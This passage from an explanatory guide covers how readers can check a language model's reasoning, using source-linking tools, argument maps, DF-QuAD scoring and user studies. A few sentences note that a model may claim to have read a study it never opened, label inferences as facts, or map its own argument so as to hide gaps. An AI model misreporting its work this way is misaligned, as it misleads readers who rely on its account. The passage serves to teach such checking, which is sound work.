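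McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, proposes criteria for testing whether an AI tool meets the rule, but reports no test results. The tool would have to cite its sources, quote their exact words, keep its assumptions consistent and revise them when new information arrives. It would also have to state facts without adding interpretation. In his example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. "The subject drove evasively" reads like another observation, but it is a judgement. The tool could suggest that the driver was trying to lose the team, provided it kept that suggestion separate from the observations and cited a source on how people evade surveillance.

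His example shows that readers can't separate evidence from inference just by looking for words like "therefore". If the memo had read "after the successful upgrade, burglaries fell to 90", the word "successful" would be the memo's whole conclusion, placed in the same sentence as a factual count.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applies a similar idea to research reports. He asks writers to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections and to indicate which considerations matter most to the conclusion. He also asks them to state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it, such as a study they examined closely, one they skimmed, an expert's opinion or a vague impression. This gives a reader more information than separating facts from judgements, because a writer who has read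 the research on street lighting and one who half remembers it could both write "studies find that lighting reduces crime".

The convention depends on writers reporting accurately on their own work. A language model can write "I examined this study closely" without having opened the study, so the reader has to treat that statement as another claim to check.

### Tools that link an answer to its evidence

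Several research groups have built tools that do part of the sorting for the reader. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a tool for text written from a table of data. Where a number would go, the model writes a placeholder that names a cell in the table, and an ordinary program fills in the value. Readers can point at the number to see which cell it came from. A placeholder can also contain a calculation. If the model had written the memo this way, with the correct formula for a percentage fall, the program would have printed 25%.

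Three of the researchers checked the links in summaries of 20 basketball games and judged more than 99% correct for both models. When the researchers instead created links by searching the table for each number in the text, fewer than half were correct.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 online workers to check four basketball summaries each against the tables, two with the links and two without. In some summaries, the researchers had replaced one figure with another from the data that differed by no more than two. With the links, workers took 20% less time, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no more likely to spot the errors.

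The time saved matters because people often skip checks that take too long. But the experiment covered only errors in figures, and the researchers acknowledge that the words around a correctly linked number can still be wrong. In the memo, both burglary counts could be linked correctly even if the claim about causes had no support.

A second technique, Highlighted Chain of Thought, extends the links to displayed reasoning. The model first repeats the question with its key facts marked, then writes out its reasoning with matching marks wherever it uses one of those facts. The reader sees each fact in the same colour in both places. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested the highlights on 63 students. Each student judged whether ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, and some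 students saw the same answers without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 55% | 72% |

The highlights made students faster but also led them to accept far more wrong answers. Judging by how widely individual scores varied, groups of this size could easily differ by six percentage points by chance, but a 17-point gap is less likely to be due to chance.

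With the highlights, students rejected 55% of wrong answers, down from 72%, and 16% of right answers, down from 21%. The sensitivity index d′, which measures how well they told wrong answers from right ones, fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. The highlights therefore didn't improve students' ability to spot wrong answers, and mostly made them readier to accept any answer.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and they estimate that highlights would raise people's overall accuracy on real sets of questions. Based on the figures in the table, highlights would do so if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it gets 90 out of 100 questions right, students with highlights would judge about 82 answers correctly, compared with 78 for students without them. But the students with highlights would accept four or five of the ten wrong answers, instead of about three.

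This is probably because the highlights show where a fact came from but not whether the model used it correctly. A student who sees every fact from the question reappear in the answer has confirmed the premises, but with a two-minute limit, she may not check the steps between them.

### Matching claims against whole documents

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that comes closer to the full procedure. It uses a model to split both a chatbot's answer and a set of scientific papers into separate claims, then matches the two lists so the reader can see which claims in the answer also appear in the papers. The tool also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. This could help with omissions, which readers of moral reasoning caught far less often than contradictions. Such a tool might have found the new counting rule, but only if the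 councillor had given it the notes to the police figures and not just the annual totals.

The matching is imperfect. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the tool recovered 88% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as claims. It recovered only 62% of the claims in a model-generated collection, though some of the apparent misses may reflect errors in that collection. The tool decides whether to warn about weak evidence by measuring how similar two passages are in meaning. This is a rough guide to whether one supports the other, because a sentence and its denial can score as very similar.

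Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the tool on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts that a model had written about plans for Mars missions, using four papers they did not know well. They had the tool for one draft and ordinary links to source passages for the other. Trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with the tool and 4.22 with ordinary links. Yet people changed the drafts by about the same amount, averaging 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means an untouched draft. Participants found the tool harder to use than the links, and the researchers suspect that learning it took attention away from editing.

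This result fits the earlier finding that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. The participants were volunteers who had about 20 minutes per draft, and they had no more time when they became warier of the model. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much people edited, not whether the edits were right, and one careful correction would barely change that measure. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether participants caught more errors.

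*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also breaks documents into parts, but it adds the unstated rule that connects a piece of evidence to a conclusion. In one worked example, a researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug improves outcomes for patients. The tool finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and four against. When she colours the evidence by source, she sees that 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. No paper states that results in mice carry over to patients, so the tool marks that step as inferred. She then limits her claim to mice, where the evidence supports it.

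The example shows what a good label can do, but the tool's designers wrote it, and their study did not measure whether anyone caught more errors. They demonstrated the tool to four professionals in consulting, product development, law and immunology, and asked how it compared with their own work. All four recognised the kinds of parts it displayed. They also said that knowing what a piece of evidence supports is different from knowing how much weight it deserves. The lawyer said that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs rulings from lower courts, and the immunologist does not treat papers as established evidence until other scientists have reviewed them. A reader outside the field may not know these conventions, and a list of labelled evidence does not include them.

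The consultant raised a different concern. He comes to understand documents by sorting them, and Vink and colleagues accept that a tool which does all the sorting may remove some of this understanding. They also warn that an explicit argument may still be incorrect.

### Do sources change what readers believe?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that readers benefit from sources. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. When it was right, they almost never disagreed.

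The participants then tried the same questions again with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. For one question, participants had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from square to square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then noticed the mistake when she checked the sources. She could also have found the error by labelling the board size as a fact and looking it up.

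Checking sources did not always work. Of the 30 occasions on which people checked them, four still ended in agreement with a wrong answer.

Sixteen people were too few to measure the effect, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of Theta's responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers kept only those that most people in a pilot got wrong.

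Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to agree when it was wrong. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both explanations and sources also made people more confident in their own answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people were less likely to follow these than the consistent ones. This agrees with the study of moral reasoning, in which people often detected contradictions. However, the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may partly explain the difference.

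The questions in this experiment are unusually easy to answer from sources. For example, a reader can check on a single page whether Brazil has two-thirds of South America's population. In the lamp memo, readers can check the four facts against sources, but no source in the table shows whether the lamps caused the fall. The result is good evidence for opening the sources, but it doesn't show that doing so helps people judge the inferences.

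It also depends on the quality of the citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that about 75% of the citations given by four AI search engines supported the sentence beside them, but only about 52% of the sentences had full support from their citations. The figures differ because a sentence can have no citation, or a citation that covers only part of it. In the later test on open biomedical questions, one grader found that nearly half of the citations supported their claim only in part.

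A reader who opens sources should therefore expect many of them to support only part of a claim. The simplest response is to cut the claim down to what the source supports, then check whether the conclusion still follows. For example, a page might support "burglary fell in Eastside in 2025" but not "burglary fell because of the lamps".

### When the source is unreliable

Suppose the memo had cited a press release from the lamp manufacturer saying that its product cut burglary by 35%. That claim would still be an inference, made by the manufacturer instead of the model, though the reader might label it a sourced fact because it matches the press release word for word. She should write down "the manufacturer claims that the lamps cut burglary by 35%", which is a fact, and then find out whether anyone else agrees.

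To check a source, a reader has to leave the page. Lateral reading means opening new tabs to see what others have written about a source before spending much time on it. Wineburg and McGrew described this habit after watching ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and trusted features such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers quickly left to look up the organisation behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time.

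People can learn to check sources this way. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues report a field study of 499 high-school students in one US school district. Students who took six 50-minute lessons improved more at judging whether online content was credible than a matched group who did not. The study tested judgements about websites, not about a model's reasoning, so it supports only the part of the procedure that deals with sources. The councillor would learn from lateral reading that the manufacturer has an interest in selling lamps. She might also find an independent trial, but she would still have to judge whether it applies to Eastside.

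### When the model does the labelling

A reader can ask the model to label its own claims, but the model may label an inference as a fact. McMahon suggests a prompt of this kind, which tells the tool to distinguish between the information in its library, its assumptions and its judgements. In response, a model might return the memo with "the lamps cut burglary by 35%" under "Facts" and only the advice to the council under "Judgements". The reader would then concentrate on whether the council should spend the money and overlook the burglary claim, which matters most.

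None of the tool studies above measured how often models make this mistake. A model could also make the opposite mistake and label nearly everything as an assumption, which would hide the important assumptions among trivial ones.

Asking the model to quote the exact passage behind each supposed fact is a good defence. The police table contains the numbers 120 and 90 and nothing about lamps, so the model would have no passage to quote for the claim about causes. If it produces one anyway, the reader can search the source for the words. If the passage is real but makes the same unsupported claim, as the press release does, they have to evaluate its author.

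She can also label the main claims herself before she looks at the model's labels. She then has to decide what each claim rests on instead of just approving the model's label. Where the two sets of labels differ, she knows to look more closely.

A reader can't check every label in a long report, and a few random checks can easily miss the mistakes. Suppose a report labels 40 statements as facts, but four are really inferences. If she checks five at random, she has a 57% chance of finding nothing wrong. She would do better to work backwards from the conclusion and check the few facts that would change it if they turned out to be guesses.

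## How does an argument map expose gaps in reasoning?

An argument map is a diagram whose boxes are claims and whose links show which claims support or oppose others. A table of labelled claims doesn't show these links. The lamp memo's unstated assumption appeared in the table only because the reader thought of it herself. Drawing a map gives her a way to look for such assumptions.

### Drawing the lamp memo

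Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe the conventions they taught to students at Princeton University:

- Each box contains one claim, and the main conclusion goes at the top.
- Premises that support a conclusion only when taken together go under a single bracket labelled "because". The group counts as one reason.
- Reasons that would support the conclusion independently get separate brackets.
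- Objections go under a bracket labelled "however".
- A dashed border marks a premise that the text leaves unstated.

Grouping is the hardest of these to get right. *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) reports that students' most common error was to draw premises as separate reasons when they need each other to support the conclusion. A map with that error wrongly implies that if one premise fails, the other still supports the conclusion. In the lamp memo, the fall in burglary is evidence about the lamps only if lamps were installed, so the burglary counts and the installation date belong in one group.

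To map the memo, the reader writes at the top its final advice that the council should fit brighter lamps across the town. She writes the reason beneath it, that brighter lamps cut burglary in Eastside, and corrects the memo's 35% to 25%. She writes the burglary counts and the date the lamps were fitted beneath that reason. She puts the 40% power saving in the same group for now, because the memo mentions it just before the word "therefore".

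Once she has rearranged the memo into a map, she finds the gap by comparing the words in each box with those in the boxes beneath it.

### Two wording rules

Neil Thomason, who also taught with argument maps, devised two rules for making this comparison. Twardy's students learned them by nickname:

- **The Rabbit Rule:** every key term in a conclusion must occur in a premise of each reason for it. As the students' version puts it, "You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits."
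- **Holding Hands:** every key term in a premise must occur in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason.

The key terms in "brighter lamps cut burglary in Eastside by 25%" include "brighter lamps", "burglary", "Eastside" and "cut". The first three appear in the boxes beneath, but "cut" doesn't. The counts show that burglary fell and the date shows when the lamps went up, but neither box includes the claim that the lamps caused the fall.

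The reader therefore needs another premise. Cutting burglary means making it lower than it would otherwise have been, so the figures of 120 and 90 show a 25% cut only if Eastside would have had 120 burglaries in 2025 without the lamps. She adds this claim to the map with a dashed border. She can now check it, and she finds an objection to it in the figures for other districts.

She uses the Holding Hands rule to remove the box about saving power, because "power" doesn't appear in any other premise or in the conclusion about burglary. If the memo had argued that the council should save electricity, she could have placed the claim higher in the map as a separate reason for the advice.

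The step to the final advice also breaks the Rabbit Rule, because "across the town" and "should" occur nowhere beneath it. Twardy gives a similar example, an editorial arguing that Australia should open safe injecting rooms because they reduce heroin deaths. His map adds the unstated premises that Australia is relevantly like the countries that already have such rooms and that the rooms would not bring other significant social costs. The lamp memo needs the same sort of premises. In the finished map, "unstated" stands in for the dashed border:

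```
The council should fit brighter lamps across the town.
└─ BECAUSE
   ├─ Brighter lamps cut burglary in Eastside by 25%.
   │  └─ BECAUSE
   │     ├─ Eastside had 120 burglaries in 2024 and 90 in 2025.
   │     ├─ Brighter lamps went up in Eastside in January 2025.
   │     └─ (unstated) Without the lamps, Eastside would have
   │        had 120 burglaries in 2025.
   │        └─ HOWEVER
   │           └─ Burglary fell just as much in districts
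   │              without new lamps.
   ├─ (unstated) The lamps would work as well in the rest
   │  of the town.
   └─ (unstated) The council should fit lamps that cut burglary
      this much, given what they cost.
```

None of this required knowledge of policing, and the rules also work on terms the reader has never seen. Suppose a chatbot writes that a drug lowers ferritin and is therefore safe for people with kidney disease. "Safe" and "kidney disease" appear in no premise, and "ferritin" appears only once. A reader who doesn't know what ferritin is can still see that the argument needs a premise connecting lower ferritin to safety in kidney disease, and she can look for a source or ask a doctor.

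### Where the rules fail

The rules compare words, so they can't detect a word that changes its meaning. Twardy's favourite example is the argument that nothing is better than steak and a crust of bread is better than nothing, so a crust of bread is better than steak. Every term has a match, but "nothing" means two different things. The lamp memo has the same kind of hidden fault, because the police counted burglaries by one rule in 2024 and another in 2025. The word "burglaries" changes its meaning within a single box, and the map still passes both tests.

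An argument that repeats its conclusion as a premise also passes, as does one with false premises. The rules don't check arithmetic either, so someone who only matched words would have found the memo's original 35% as acceptable as 25%.

A reader can also supply the wrong missing premise. Twardy found that people tend to make the premise too strong. When his third-year students mapped a text on cognitive bias, they often added "People see what they expect", which describes delusion better than ordinary bias. A reader of the lamp memo could likewise add that any fall in burglary after new lamps must be due to the lamps. That premise would satisfy the Rabbit Rule, but it is easy to refute, and the memo's author doesn't need to believe it.

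Most of the third-year students also put a theory beneath the experiment meant to support it, because the theory explained the result. In the memo, the lamps may explain the fall in burglary, but the fall is evidence for the claim about the lamps, so it belongs beneath that claim.

For the first half of the semester, Twardy's university students usually left the most important unstated premise out of their maps, although he writes that any 12-year-old can match the words to see whether a map follows the Rabbit Rule. He thinks the students filled in the premise mentally without noticing, and he observes that people spot violations of the rule far more easily in someone else's map.

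### Does practice in mapping improve reasoning?

Most research on mapping measures whether students who practise it for a semester get better at reasoning in general. Twardy taught about 135 first-year students at the University of Melbourne, who took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test before and after the course. Their scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations on average, about twice the gain other researchers had estimated for the whole first year of university. The course had no control group.

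Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 before-and-after studies of such courses, including Twardy's. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, and 0.85 in the 15 courses that made mapping their main activity. He compares these gains with an average of 0.34 for university teaching of critical thinking in general. Van Gelder developed the Melbourne course and its software, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he acknowledges that nobody had yet run a randomised trial.

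The California test may also make mapping look more effective than it is. Cullen and colleagues point out that its two versions aren't equivalent and its results are hard to interpret. When other researchers gave students both this test and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, the effects were only a third as large on the LSAT.

Cullen and colleagues therefore used real LSAT questions and added a control group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. Each week they attended a three-hour class, spent about five and a half hours on problem sets, and received detailed comments from instructors. The 56 control students took ordinary Princeton courses.

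On average, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the beginning, and control students answered 0.5 more. The difference between these averages was 0.71 times the standard deviation of the improvements (the effect size, d). Control students had started with higher scores, which left them less room to improve. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay also gave higher marks to 15 seminar students than to 44 students from a lecture course.

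The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. Most of the control students they recruited had wanted a place but not got one, which makes the groups more similar but not necessarily equivalent. The control students also had no training in analysing arguments by any method, so, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of roughly 100 hours of practice with expert feedback.

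Reviews of the wider literature are positive but cautious. Fairleigh Dickinson University (FDU, 2026) announced a meta-analysis of 14 studies by Lin and colleagues, who found significant improvements in critical thinking and academic writing. The announcement doesn't give the size of the improvements. The improvements were largest among multilingual students and people learning English. They were also largest when teachers used maps in focused, guided lessons instead of throughout a course. The last result is hard to reconcile with van Gelder's finding that the most intensive courses produced the largest gains.

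*Charting the field* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies from higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which did not assign students to groups at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies measured success in so many ways that Chang and colleagues found them hard to compare. Some studies suggested that novices struggle to organise and link claims without help.

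Practice with maps therefore probably improves reasoning, though it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the maps themselves. This evidence all comes from students who learned to make maps. A councillor who receives a finished map with a memo has had no such training. Experiments that show people finished maps of a model's reasoning test the effect of reading a map rather than learning to make one.

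### Putting numbers on a map

Some researchers have language models draw the map, then use a formula to calculate how well it supports the conclusion. The map is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, in which "bipolar" means that arguments can support or attack a claim. Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1. Working up from the bottom of the map, the formula adjusts each argument's score according to the arguments that support or attack it.

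A common formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". As *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets it out, it first combines all the supporters of a claim into one number, S, and all its attackers into another, A. For supporters with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on:

S = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

The same formula gives A from the strengths of the attackers, and S or A is zero if there are none. The claim's base score, b, then moves towards 1 or 0, depending on which is larger:

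- **If S is larger:** final score = b + (1 − b) × (S − A)
- **If A is larger:** final score = b − b × (A − S)
- **If they are equal:** final score = b

For example, suppose the claim that the lamps cut burglary in Eastside has a neutral base score of 0.5. One supporting argument, that burglary fell after the lamps went up, has a strength of 0.6. Another, that burglars prefer dark streets, has a strength of 0.5. Their combined strength is S = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90.

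Now add the fact that the memo left out, that burglary fell just as much in districts without new lamps, with a strength of 0.9. It could attack the claim itself, since it suggests that the lamps made no difference. It could also attack the first supporting argument, since it undermines the comparison between the two years. Either choice is defensible, but they lead to very different scores:

| Map | S | A | Final score |
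|---|---|---|---|
| Without the omitted fact | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Omitted fact attacks the claim | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Omitted fact attacks the first supporting argument | 0.53 | 0 | 0.77 |

A precise-looking score can therefore depend on where someone drew an arrow. If nobody adds the missing fact, the formula gives the claim a high score of 0.90.

DF-QuAD also treats every supporter as an independent reason, which is the error that Twardy's students made most often. Suppose the map has separate boxes for the fall in burglary and the installation of the lamps, each with a strength of 0.9. If the reader discovers that nobody installed the lamps and sets that box to zero, the claim's strength drops only from 0.995 to 0.95, even though the argument fails without the lamps.

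### ArgLLMs

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) used these formulas to build systems they call ArgLLMs. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. The model scores each argument, DF-QuAD calculates a final score for the claim from these scores, and the system labels the claim true if the final score is above 0.5.

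Each box in the map contains a whole short argument instead of a single claim. This keeps together premises that depend on each other, but it also hides any gap between them inside the box. A reader still has to break up the argument herself to find the gap.

The boxes in the map determine the verdict, whereas a model's ordinary displayed reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because the model had given a fallacious opposing argument a score of 0.9. When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the label changed to true. Freedman and colleagues proved that with DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's score. This holds even when a user's change is mistaken. Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested the system with people.

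The base score can affect the final score more than the arguments do. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model gave the supporting argument 0.85 and the opposing one 0.70, and the final score was 0.75. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the final score would have been 0.575. The model's base score must have been about 0.71, so it had most of its confidence in the claim before it considered either argument.

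Accuracy followed the same pattern. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly. An ArgLLM with one argument on each side was right 83% of the time when GPT-4o supplied the base score, but only 74% of the time when the base score was 0.5.

The problem persists with newer models. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and other discussions. It was right 74.4% of the time when it answered directly, but an ArgLLM with neutral base scores was right 65.7% of the time, and a second layer of arguments lowered this to 64.6%.

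Han and colleagues' own method did better, reaching 78.4% accuracy. It takes the base score from another model's direct answer and scores each argument separately from its link with the claim above. When they merged those two scores, accuracy fell to 76.7%. A reader can make the same distinction without software. It may be almost certainly true that the lamps use 40% less power, but this has no bearing on burglary, so the link scores zero and so does the product of the two scores.

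### Changing a premise in Glassbox

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov et al., 2026) describes a chat program that displays an argument map beside each answer. The program chooses among four formats for the map. One links logical formulas by named rules, one uses probabilities, and one uses the supports and attacks described above. The fourth, named after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, has a dedicated place for the "warrant", the often unstated premise that connects the evidence to the claim.

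Other models check each map and vote on whether it is good enough. If the map fails the vote, the original model repairs it. Users can read the votes and the rejected drafts, and in the two numerical formats they can also change the map.

In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth review request in one month. Two of three judging models reject the first map because its supporting arguments aren't connected to the claim. The repaired map gives accepting the request a score of 40%. The researcher thinks the model has underestimated how much time is available and raises the argument about time from 0.60 to 0.90, which increases the score to 52%. After the researcher submits the change with a note, the model drops an objection about other commitments, and the score rises to 63%.

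Of the 23-point rise in the score, only the first 12 points come directly from the edited premise, and the other 11 come from the model's new map. To see the effect of a correction alone, users have to check the score before they submit the correction.

Nowak and colleagues tested whether drawing maps makes the models' answers less accurate. For this test, they switched off the judging models and used three benchmarks: HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most likely continuation of a passage; the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions; and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several steps.

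| Accuracy (%) | No map | Logical | Toulmin | Support/attack | Probability | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HellaSwag | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HLE | 20.2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HellaSwag | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
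| Claude Haiku 5.5, HLE | 25.6 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that maps cause no systematic loss of accuracy, which fairly describes the results for Claude Haiku 5.5. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, 11 of the 15 scores with a map are lower than the score without one, two of them by about five points, so maps may slightly reduce accuracy for some models.

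The table doesn't show whether the maps help people find errors. Nowak and colleagues haven't tested this yet, but they plan to insert errors and check whether people find them. They also haven't compared the judging models' votes with human opinions.

### Who draws the map?

A model can draw a map in seconds, but if it maps its own argument, it can hide the gap and make the reasoning look sounder than it is. It might write the lamp memo's evidence as "the lamps cut burglaries from 120 to 90" and the conclusion as "the lamps cut burglary by 25%". This passes the Rabbit Rule because the paraphrase adds the word "cut" to the evidence. The model could also give the missing premise a solid border, as if the memo had stated it.

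Copying the text's exact words into the boxes prevents the first problem. To guard against the second, the reader can look for each solid box's claim in the text and make the border dashed if the claim isn't there. In Glassbox, she can also open the rejected drafts, which may show weak points that the model has since fixed.

The layout can also mislead. Van Amelsvoort and Schilperoord report four experiments on this effect in *How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions*. In the first, the boxes were empty, and participants imagined arguments in them before choosing. DF-QuAD has a similar weakness because it rewards repetition. One argument with a strength of 0.5 gives S = 0.5, but if a model writes the same argument in four ways, S rises to 0.94. Readers should merge boxes that make the same point before they look at the score.

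A reader who draws the map herself avoids these problems but needs much more time. Twardy estimates that mapping a two-paragraph argument properly takes about 30 minutes, and he spent over an hour on an argument by David Hume that he already knew well. She may also misread the text. When Twardy's students mapped a newspaper letter of only a few lines, they disagreed even about its conclusion.

The reader can save time by drawing only the main conclusion and the reasons directly beneath it, applying the two rules, and then comparing the result with the model's map. For the lamp memo, two boxes are enough to show that "across the town" is missing. She can then do the same one level down for the premise she trusts least.

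## Do maps and other layouts help people find errors in a model's reasoning?

Three experiments tested whether people find more errors when a model's reasoning comes as a finished map or in some other layout, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people did best with a diagram. In another, they did better with plain text than with more structured formats. In the third, a map helped people with one kind of puzzle but made them do worse on another.

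### School mathematics in four layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 US undergraduates worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies to get 50. Each participant saw ten solutions, all in one of four layouts:

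- Plain text gave the steps in ordinary sentences.
- Interactive text showed the steps one at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back.
- Pseudo-code turned each step into a line of a simple program, such as one that divides the width in inches by 12.
- The interactive graph put each quantity in a box and joined the boxes with arrows, so that an arrow for "÷ 12" led from 60 inches to 5 feet.

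The three interactive layouts also had a side panel with the problem and a summary of its key numbers, and they gave each quantity its own colour.

Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong unit conversion, a missing step or an invented detail. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it was wrong, had to name the faulty step. They had no time limit.

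| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive layouts beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, although the result for interactive text was only just statistically significant. The differences in time, and the differences in accuracy among the interactive layouts, could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for graphs in particular. The graph scored twelve percentage points higher than plain text, but interactive text scored seven points higher without any diagram, so the side panel, the colours or the buttons may have produced much of the gain.

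The 85.6% includes the one sound solution each person saw, so it is not quite a hit rate. Anyone who called all ten solutions wrong would have scored 90%, which is better than any group's average. Still, the hit rate must have been between 84% and 95% with the graph and between 71% and 82% with plain text, depending on how people judged the sound solution. People with the graph therefore caught more errors, but they may also have called the sound solution wrong more often. The localisation results are more convincing, because being more suspicious doesn't help anyone work out which of four to seven steps is wrong.

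Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same overall test result for accuracy, localisation and time. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, so their statistics call for some caution. Their results for comparisons between pairs of layouts do differ from one another.

The benefit of the interactive text is surprising because Nguyen and colleagues found that coloured highlights made students accept more wrong answers. Those students had a time limit and saw the whole solution at once. They also saw far fewer errors than Zhou's participants, who were shown one in almost every solution and may have come to expect them. Colour may be less likely to mislead readers who are already looking for mistakes, but neither experiment tested this.

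### Six ways of writing out the steps

Lim and colleagues compared six written formats but no diagrams. They had GPT-5 solve problems using six prompting methods, each producing a different kind of explanation. The problems came from school mathematics, questions that combine facts from several documents, and a set of logic and language puzzles. The researchers kept the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly with every method, and planted errors in some of the explanations for nine of those problems.

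The 50 participants were students recruited from classes at one university. For the error-finding task, each judged explanations of a single problem in all six formats. Some explanations were sound and others were flawed. The participants later voted for the format they had found most helpful overall, though five saw no difference.

| Format | What the reader sees | False alarms | Faulty step identified | Votes |
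|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | An answer given directly, without a request for reasoning | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Plain step-by-step text | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Self-Consistency | Reasoning from repeated attempts, with how often they agreed | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
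| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered in order | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application to the problem | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

The localisation figures include only people who named a step in a flawed explanation. Self-Consistency has more judgements because participants rated several attempts separately.

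Plain step-by-step text did best on both measures, but the evidence for its lower false-alarm rate is weak. The difference between 7.7% and 19.2% is two people raising a false alarm instead of five. Some of them may not have thought there was an error, because the researchers counted "I cannot determine" as flagging one. The difference in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance, since one person named the wrong step with plain text, compared with nine with Plan-and-Solve.

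However, the format may not be the cause. The prompting methods produced texts that differed in wording, length and level of detail, and the researchers planted errors separately in each text. The faulty step in a Plan-and-Solve explanation may therefore have been harder to identify than the one in the plain text. For the questions that combine several documents, the researchers planted errors only in the Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts texts.

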